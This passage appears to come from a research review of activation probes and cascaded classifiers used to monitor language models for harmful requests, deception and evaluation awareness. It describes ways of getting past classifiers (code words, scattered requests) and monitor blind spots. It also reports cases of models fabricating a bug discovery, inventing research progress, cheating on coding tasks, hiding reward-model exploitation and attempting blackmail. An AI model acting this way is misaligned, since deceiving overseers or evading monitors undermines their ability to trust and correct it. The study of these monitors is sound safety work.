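The cascade uses two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass as harmless, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and often overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Because the probe alone decides the extreme cases, nothing checks its most confident false alarms.

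All the monitors were weak against disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the rolling attention probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. The findings informed Google DeepMind's production probes, but these error rates come from the study's test sets, not live traffic. The study covers only prompts, so it does not test whether a probe can catch a harmful answer partway through.

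### Spending more compute on the probe

Some methods fall between a simple probe and a separate language model. In prompted probing, the developer adds a description of the monitoring task to the text and runs a probe on the resulting activations. Sparse-autoencoder probes use most of their extra compute in advance, to train a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The probe then takes those features as input.

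Tillman and Mossing tested both ideas in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). McKenzie and colleagues report that some of Tillman and Mossing's probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting the model for a judgement. McKenzie and colleagues needed examples from the intended setting to get the same result. They suggest the difference arose because Tillman and Mossing's training data were closer to the test data, and because their own prompts made the language model harder to beat.

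Truncated polynomial classifiers, which Oldfield and colleagues introduced in 2025, add products of activation entries to the linear score:

f(a) = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + …

The products let the classifier respond to combinations that a weighted sum cannot capture. It can compute the linear part first and add higher-order terms only when the result is uncertain, so a single probe works as a cascade. 8,192 entries form about 34 million different pairs, so the amount of computation rises quickly unless the developer restricts the weights.

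A developer can also retrain part of the model itself. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) copied the last layer of a language model and trained the copy as a classifier that reuses the activations of all earlier layers. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 25% of the main model's compute. They estimated that the retrained layer needs roughly 4%, which is again only an illustrative figure.

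### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's monitors for dangerous requests and answers, trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of what is allowed. The first version used separate language models for prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the monitored model. Attackers could get past it by scattering a request through a codebase, or by telling the model to use code words such as "food flavorings" for chemicals.

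*Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Running it on everything cost 50% more than the older system, so the researchers first put a smaller language model in front of it. The smaller model cost a third as much as an updated version of the main classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cost formula gives

C = C₂/3 + 0.10C₂ ≈ 0.43C₂

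The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total compute, which matches the paper's figure. Replacing this stage with a linear probe removes almost all of its compute. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so C is roughly 0.055C₂, about an eighth of the earlier total. The paper also reports an eightfold reduction, and a fortyfold reduction compared with the single large classifier.

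The probe reads all layers of the model. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, it did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and using fewer layers made it worse. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than those of another language model were, so combining the two reduced errors more. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score for exchanges that reach the second stage:

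z = 0.55z_probe + 0.45z_classifier

In a month-long shadow deployment, the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results and flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Anthropic's post compares this rate with 0.38% for the original system, but the paper gives only 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore less computation rather than fewer refusals.

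Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is plausibly more robust, but the difference could be due to chance. No tester found one method that worked on all eight target questions.

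### Probes in live use

Anthropic has since extended probes to cybersecurity. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using probes to flag potential misuse as the model generated responses. Cyber Security News reported six new cybersecurity probes.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a cascade like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a language-model classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long agentic tasks because these could enable widespread abuse. Security professionals can apply for an exemption from some of the blocks.

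Anthropic also used its monitoring probes when measuring how often the safeguards block legitimate searches for software vulnerabilities. It had a language model grade a sample of the traffic the probes had picked out.

Outside testers attacked the Opus 5 safeguards before release. One firm completed a single harmful task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work on other tasks. Three automated or manual efforts by other firms completed no harmful tasks. The testers faced the probe, the second classifier and the model's own refusals together, so the results cannot show how many attacks the probe would catch by itself.

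## What such monitors have detected

A second language model can usually find a cyberattack request by reading the conversation. Activations could be more useful for detecting states that the text does not show, such as the monitored model's intention to deceive or its suspicion that the conversation is a test. These states are also hard to verify. Researchers usually label them from the text, from the source of the prompt or with another interpretability method, so a probe's measured accuracy is only as reliable as those labels.

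### Strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect answers in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. Their main training set contains no actual deception. It consists of paired examples in which the user tells Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other. The same true statement follows both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth." They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the remaining text could still have led to a true or false ending. They fitted a logistic regression at layer 22 of 80 and averaged its token scores over each answer.

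The probe was tested on answers that Llama wrote itself. In the role-play set, Llama plays a character with a reason to lie. In the insider-trading sets, it acts as a trader who has used an illegal tip, reports the trade to a manager, and then answers the manager's direct question about the tip. In the sandbagging set, the system prompt tells it to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science.

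| Test set | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

At a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. These figures overstate the probe's precision, because many honest answers in the same scenarios as the deceptive ones also scored above the threshold. The probe seems to respond partly to the topic of deception. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since reading the activations two layers later cut the detection rate on both insider-trading sets to nearly zero.

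Some of the probe's errors are easy to explain. It gave one of its highest scores to an employee's honest confession of having exaggerated their role in a project. A student's apology for late work, which included an invented family emergency, scored just below the threshold because the probe rated the rest of the apology as honest, lowering the average.

GPT-4o read and labelled most of the answers, using a definition of deception written for each set. For sandbagging, a program took the label from the model's written reasoning. The researchers left out ambiguous answers and dropped one scenario because they couldn't tell whether Llama was lying or confused. The remaining deception was therefore visible in the transcripts. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe when it judged the transcripts with a single general prompt, but it had an advantage because it had also produced most of the labels.

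In the study, a probe trained on very simple data worked on quite different kinds of deception. This does not establish that the probe can find deception that a text monitor would miss. The probe separated honest from deceptive answers on identical boilerplate tokens, but activations at those tokens can contain information from earlier text, which a text monitor can also read.

### Harder tests of deception probes

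von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, a model gave a true answer as a helpful assistant and a false one in character.

Most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same character prompt. The table shows the AUROC of some of the probes before and after this change.

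| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
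| Simple facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows use training data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Their main probe did worse than guessing once the prompts were the same.

A likely cause is that the earlier probes had learned to detect obedience, which usually goes together with honesty in their training data. The format test supports this explanation. It pairs a question such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes rated the wrong answers as more truthful. A character prompt also separates obedience from honesty, because a model told to play a flat-earther disobeys the prompt if it says that the Earth is round.

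The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on examples where the system prompt demands a false answer. It stayed above 0.9 with all three models. Its perfect score on the format test is less impressive because they designed its training data to remove this particular confusion, and others probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the format test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

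The labels in this study are more objective because the questions have known answers that the models give correctly by default. For the same reason, a text monitor could detect the false answers by checking the facts, as the researchers did with Llama-3.3-70B when they built the dataset.

Detecting lies that the transcript doesn't reveal is a more important test for a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of lies grouped by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Detectors often failed on types of lie they weren't built for, particularly when a reader couldn't identify the lie from the transcript.

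*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for using different probes for different kinds of deception. It tests probes trained on simple facts against ten deception datasets, then compares the probe with the best average score to the best probe for each dataset. The best probe for each dataset is chosen using the test results, so the comparison gives an upper limit on what a developer could gain by matching probes to datasets.

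### Evaluation-awareness probes

Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself suggest a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used probes on Llama-3.3-70B instead. They computed difference-of-means vectors from six training sets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. One pair of examples contrasts the activations at the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?"

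Researchers tested the probes on a benchmark of evaluation and deployment prompts. The probe they chose for further experiments, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose its layer. Length and special characters are also weak substitutes for a text monitor, since neither uses the meaning of the words.

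The labels give each prompt's source, which may not match whether the model recognised it as a test. The probe's errors suggest it partly tracks style. Prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark items. It classified all the insider-trading prompts and 94% of the sandbagging prompts as tests. Adding the probe vectors to the activations had almost no effect on sandbagging.

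*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tests this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting prompts in benchmark format and matching their lengths. It concludes that probes may be tracking a prompt's format instead of the context in which someone uses the model. The study covers only one model and linear probes, so a different kind of probe might still find evaluation awareness.

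### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so it can reveal a suspicion that nobody put on a watch list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ(z). Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

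E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This formula does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers first train both copies on short summaries of text to keep the descriptions readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affects the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in their meaning and not in a hidden code.

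The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more reliable.

To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any description. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never referred to a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. But on a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the model's text, because the 50 random tokens often missed the passage that mentioned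 a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what the model believes, so they test whether their measure rises and falls when they change conditions that should affect the belief. They also note that their "any of 50 tokens" rule is arbitrary, so the results are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

### The J-lens score for evaluation awareness

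The autoencoder generates a paragraph for every activation it describes, so a dot product that gave similar results would take far less compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the autoencoder with the J-lens score that contrasts "fictional" and "simulation" with control words. The test covered about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6, each at the start of a model turn. The autoencoder flagged 198 of them, or 0.2%. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

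An AUROC of 0.853 is good agreement with the reference labels, but it would be too low for an alarm. If the scores of the flagged and unflagged positions were both bell-shaped with equal spread, the two groups' averages would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of the unflagged positions would then catch about 20% of the flagged ones. Over all 94,000 positions, that means about 40 matches and 940 false alarms. The reference labels also come from another imperfect method that reads the same model's activations, so both methods could share some errors.

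Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the autoencoder study's three tests with the J-lens score. The first used transcripts from runs in which researchers had steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The score moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. This is fairly weak evidence if the steering vector v is still present when the activations are scored, because adding αv to an activation h changes the dot product w·h by αw·v regardless of how the model processes the conversation.

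The second test used prompts that Claude had rewritten to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The average score fell on all eleven evaluations, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. A text monitor can also detect this kind of change, and a separate Claude grader often judged the rewritten prompts more realistic. But the grader's judgement measures how artificial a prompt looks, which the model being tested may not have detected.

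The third test compared 16 evaluations with internal use of Claude. The four highest-scoring evaluations were two to three points above the internal conversations. Twelve evaluations scored higher than the coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than the chat conversations. In the six that didn't outscore the chat conversations, the model may not have recognised the test, or the score may not have reflected that it did, and the comparison can't show which.

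### A test with a known label

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses the missing ground truth by training a model to write "§" in its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that do this, then trained it to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning while still writing the symbol.

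How often the model writes the symbol depends strongly on what the model is told. On a set of harmful requests, it wrote the symbol in 5% of answers, but in 94% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation. When the prompt ruled out an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began reasoning. They used ten linear probes, 22 J-lens readouts and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They had built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC for five of them.

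| Method | Real user chats | Reasoning puzzles | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from prompts that state the setting | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Probe from reasoning that mentions tests | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's readout | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| J-lens, longer word lists | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
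| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are datasets for studying evaluation awareness, and none of the methods did well on both. The second and fourth rows show the best of the ten probes and the best of the 22 readouts, chosen using these same results, so their medians are probably a little high. On the reasoning puzzles, the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any method in the table.

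This is the most direct test of evaluation-awareness monitors so far, and they did poorly. However, the symbol is an imperfect label because it tends to appear on questions that look like exam items, and much less often on requests that the original model identified as possible safety tests. A monitor that detects safety tests could therefore score badly against this label. The study also covers only one fairly small model, and the J-lens may work better on larger ones.

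### Suspicious words in audits

Most of the evidence from models in public use is individual transcripts. In one session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues saw "panic" in the J-lens at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before any word related to deception appeared in its text. The model then discussed the fabrication in its text, so a text monitor could have caught it slightly later.

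In another audit, a tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. At a position inside the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". These words suggest an explanation for the model's behavior that the text does not contain. But the researchers selected these examples, so the examples do not show how often the same words appear in harmless conversations.

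### Two models with implanted misbehaviour

If researchers train a model to misbehave, they know what a monitor should find. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They compared four versions:

- a baseline without the training that led to cheating
- the model after reading invented documents about ways to cheat
- the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat
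- that model after safety training, which removed only part of the misbehaviour

They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test the code had to pass. At the start of each reply, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens's top ten.

One prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers. When the researchers made the reply begin with "I", the baseline's top words included "code" and "request", while those of the other three versions included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 prompts, words like these were almost absent from the baseline's top words. They were already common after the invented documents, increased after reinforcement learning and decreased after safety training. The effect was weaker over the first 20 tokens of replies the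 models wrote freely.

The words appeared before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so they may partly reflect the subject of the documents. They are better evidence of something unusual in the training than of dishonesty in a particular reply. The replies to these prompts showed no sign of the problem, so a text monitor could have detected it only on tasks where the model actually cheated.

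The second model learned in training that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. It also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a baseline model, and the logit lens found neither in the second model.

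In both experiments, the researchers knew roughly which words to look for. The results come from ranks in a full readout, not from dot-product scores, and they don't show how many false alarms a monitor for these words would raise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of the second model to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates on its own. With an autoencoder, the agent could discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, even without access to the training data. Features from sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer also mattered here, as descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

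Text search worked well when the agent had the right text. Given only the pretraining data, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The autoencoder gave no further benefit.

### Comparing tools for an auditing agent

An agent can also use the J-lens to read activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave an agent six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and asked it to assess 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. The agent could request a readout at any token. Depending on the condition, it received the J-lens's top 25 words at one layer, an autoencoder's description, or a list of sparse-autoencoder features. Another language model scored each assessment out of 10, half for the conclusion and half for the evidence.

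The J-lens did about as well as the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. Those four covered evaluation awareness, planning a rhyme, misreporting a calculator's result, and a geometry problem where the model kept writing an answer it represented internally as wrong. The J-lens did slightly better than sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one.

The J-lens agent did much worse than the natural-language autoencoder agent on the other two transcripts. In one, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the model answered 42. The J-lens agent scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the autoencoder agent. The J-lens agent saw the word "reward" but could not establish whether the model had recognised that its answer met a hidden goal.

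In the other, Opus answered an English message in Russian. The J-lens agent scored 6.0 and the autoencoder agent 9.9. The autoencoder's descriptions supported the claim that the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed no specifically Russian words that early.

The autoencoder had an advantage because the correct answers came from the study that introduced it. Its explanation of the Russian reply has some independent support. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

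All three agents could read the transcripts, but none worked from the transcripts alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much any of the readouts helped.

### Controlling for output confidence

A monitor can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which take almost no extra computation to read. A probe may measure little more than the confidence these probabilities express. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this with probes that predict the model's loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

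Carmichael measured the rank correlation between probe scores and losses, then removed the part explained by the highest next-token probability and the length of the activation. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Controlling for the spread of the output probabilities as well reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%.

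The remaining signal varied widely between models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept a clear signal, while versions with 3 and 8 billion kept almost none. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained on Wikipedia text flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed. Flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five, so this figure alone does not show that the probe is useful.

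The 60.3% figure applies to prediction errors, and a deception or evaluation-awareness probe could lose much more or much less. This is worth checking because true statements are often also the ones to which a model assigns the highest probability. A developer can test whether the probe still separates positive and negative examples that have similar output confidence.

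## Whether the model itself uses the direction

A high AUROC shows that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the probe's vector points the same way as the model's own encoding of the concept, or that the model uses that encoding. Accuracy on new examples supports decodability, provided the probe also beats suitable controls. Finding the direction of the encoding requires knowing how activations vary, and showing that the model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing what the model then does.

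### Control tasks

A trained probe can do well by memorising which inputs go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Its control task gives every distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the paper's tests, probes that were small neural networks were much less selective than linear probes, though about equally accurate on the real task.

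The random labels have to recur in the test data. If every example had its own random label, any probe would score 50% on new examples, and the control wouldn't measure memorising. To check a deception probe, a developer could give each scenario template a random label, then train a probe on some texts from each template and test it on others. If the probe reached 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, it could have got most of its score by recognising templates. The 95% would then no longer be good evidence that the activations contain information about deception, though they still might. Testing on new templates addresses the same problem more directly.

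### Random directions

Even a random vector can separate two sets of texts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* tests random directions as detectors on 11 tasks, such as telling requests for C++ code from requests for Python. At each layer, a small linear model learned from up to 100 prompts to turn the score into a yes or no. Random directions averaged 66% to 68% accuracy over all layers, depending on the model, and 85% to 96% at the best layer for each task, compared with about 50% for guessing. RFM probes averaged 93% to 97% over all layers.

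Random directions do this well because the number of dimensions cancels out. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/n of the squared distance between the class averages, but also only 1/n of the variance within the classes. The typical separation is therefore about

‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(tr Σ)

standard deviations, which is Henry's measure S when both classes have the same covariance. If the scores are bell-shaped, an S of 1.2 gives random directions an average accuracy of about 67%.

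A fair comparison with random directions applies the probe's whole procedure to them, including the choice of layer and sign. Without a fitted sign, the directions that rank the two classes in reverse cancel out the others, so the average AUROC is 0.5 however easy the concept is to detect.

### Filters and patterns

The weights that best detect a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained the difference for brain recordings, in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They call the weights a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. For a filter w and activations with covariance Σ, the pattern is

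a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation entry and the score, divided by the variance of the score.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, the discriminant vector was (2.78, −2.22). Multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives

(2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22, 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22) = (1, 0)

The difference of means shows that the concept raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The filter has a large negative weight on x₂ only because x₂ helps cancel the noise in x₁. Someone who read the filter as a description of the model's encoding would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers x₂.

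The same mistake can spoil an ablation. Suppose a researcher removes the component along the discriminant, which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1, from every activation. The average activation with the concept moves from (1, 0) to (0.39, 0.49), while the average without it stays at (0, 0). A new probe could still separate the classes with an AUROC of about 0.63. Removing the component along (1, 0) instead would leave only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so no probe could do better than guessing. Unchanged behaviour after removing the discriminant would therefore be poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

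A pattern still only summarizes the examples. If the texts with the concept are also longer than the others, the difference of means will include the effect of length.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch formalize the linear representation hypothesis for the last layer and relate the vectors used to read a concept to those used to write it. At that layer, a token's logit is the dot product of the activation and the token's unembedding vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore the dot product of the activation and the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, "queen" minus "king". A difference like this is the reading vector for male to female. Adding it to the activation raises the odds of "queen" against "king", but it can also change unrelated odds.

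For example, suppose the reading vectors are g = (1, 0) for male to female and f = (0.6, 0.8) for English to French. Adding g raises the log-odds of female words by 1 and those of French words by 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) is better for writing the concept, because adding it also raises the log-odds of female words by 1 but leaves those of French words unchanged (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0).

Park and colleagues find writing vectors by replacing the ordinary dot product with one in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Their causal inner product of two unembedding vectors x and y is

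⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The writing vector is C⁻¹ times the reading vector. In the example, if gender and language vary equally and independently across the vocabulary, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹g is (1, −0.75).

This resembles Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filter to pattern, but uses a different matrix. Theirs is the covariance of activations, so the pattern depends on the texts. Park and colleagues instead compute the matrix from the model's output vectors, which makes their writing vector depend on how the model turns activations into words.

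J-lens vectors are reading vectors. In the J-lens's linear approximation, adding the vector for "France" raises the logit of every word whose own vector has a positive dot product with it. Intervening with J-lens vectors can therefore have side effects on related words.

### Swapping one concept for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses swaps to test whether Claude models act on what the J-lens shows. A swap takes the part of an activation that is a combination of two J-lens vectors and exchanges their coefficients, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If "spider" has a coefficient of 3 and "ant" has 0.5, the swap gives "spider" 0.5 and "ant" 3.

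When the researchers made this swap as Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

A swap might also work because the vector for an intermediate concept already contains some of the answer. For instance, the vector for "France" could overlap with the one for "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model computes the intermediate first and then uses it.

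This result may not hold for smaller models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step on two-step factual questions. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The experiments on misspelt words and on several languages replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which he thinks could be due to errors in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

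### Which part of a concept vector matters

Gurnee and colleagues also tested concept vectors built without the J-lens. For each concept, they took Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the result with a combination of 16 J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. This approximation accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

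They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token position, they swapped the model's choice for another item, and counted the swap as a success if the new item was among the top five outputs. Swaps along the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along the rest. Swaps with the items' own J-lens vectors succeeded in 88%.

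The gap between 59% and 5% is large, but the test favours the J-lens part in two ways. First, the model's task is to say a word, and J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that most affect which words a model says. Second, the researchers scaled every change to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so equal scaling magnifies it nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The result therefore shows how much each part can do at equal strength, not how much it does at its natural strength.

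A test with two-step questions avoids the first problem, because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The researchers built a difference-of-means probe for each intermediate concept and split it into a part made from 25 J-lens vectors, which held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swaps along the J-lens part changed the top answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder.

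Swapping the rest therefore had a considerable effect. To find out how, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coefficients at their original values in all later computation, and the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. They conclude that most of the effect passes through the J-lens part. But holding those coefficients fixed also preserves the model's signal for the original concept, which may outweigh the new one, so the 6% could understate the effect the rest can have by other routes.

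### Readable but unused

The same concept can affect one task but not another, even when a monitor can detect it in both. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task with passages in Spanish and other languages. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four. The researchers then swapped that name for another language's.

| Task | Effect of swapping Spanish for French |
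|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | The word for "hello" changes from "Hola" to "Bonjour" |
| Continue the passage | The model keeps writing fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The model must have some other representation of Spanish to keep writing it. A monitor for "Spanish" would give similar scores in all four cases, even though the model relies on the measured direction in only the first two.

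A concept can also affect behaviour without appearing in the J-lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke lines at roughly the right place, but its J-lens readouts contained almost no numbers. Changing any J-lens count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same change turned an answer of 46 into 65.

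These results suggest that J-lens vectors matter most when a model has to report a concept or use it in a new way. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer relies on these vectors.

### Removing evaluation awareness

The intervention most relevant to safety used a test of whether an AI assistant resorts to blackmail. The assistant has access to company email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", that had ranked high in the J-lens on six versions of the test. They removed the components along those tokens' vectors from Sonnet 4.5's middle and late layers at every position, and ran each version 30 times.

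After ablation, the model's reasoning stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group by chance about once in 10,000 times. In most ablated runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

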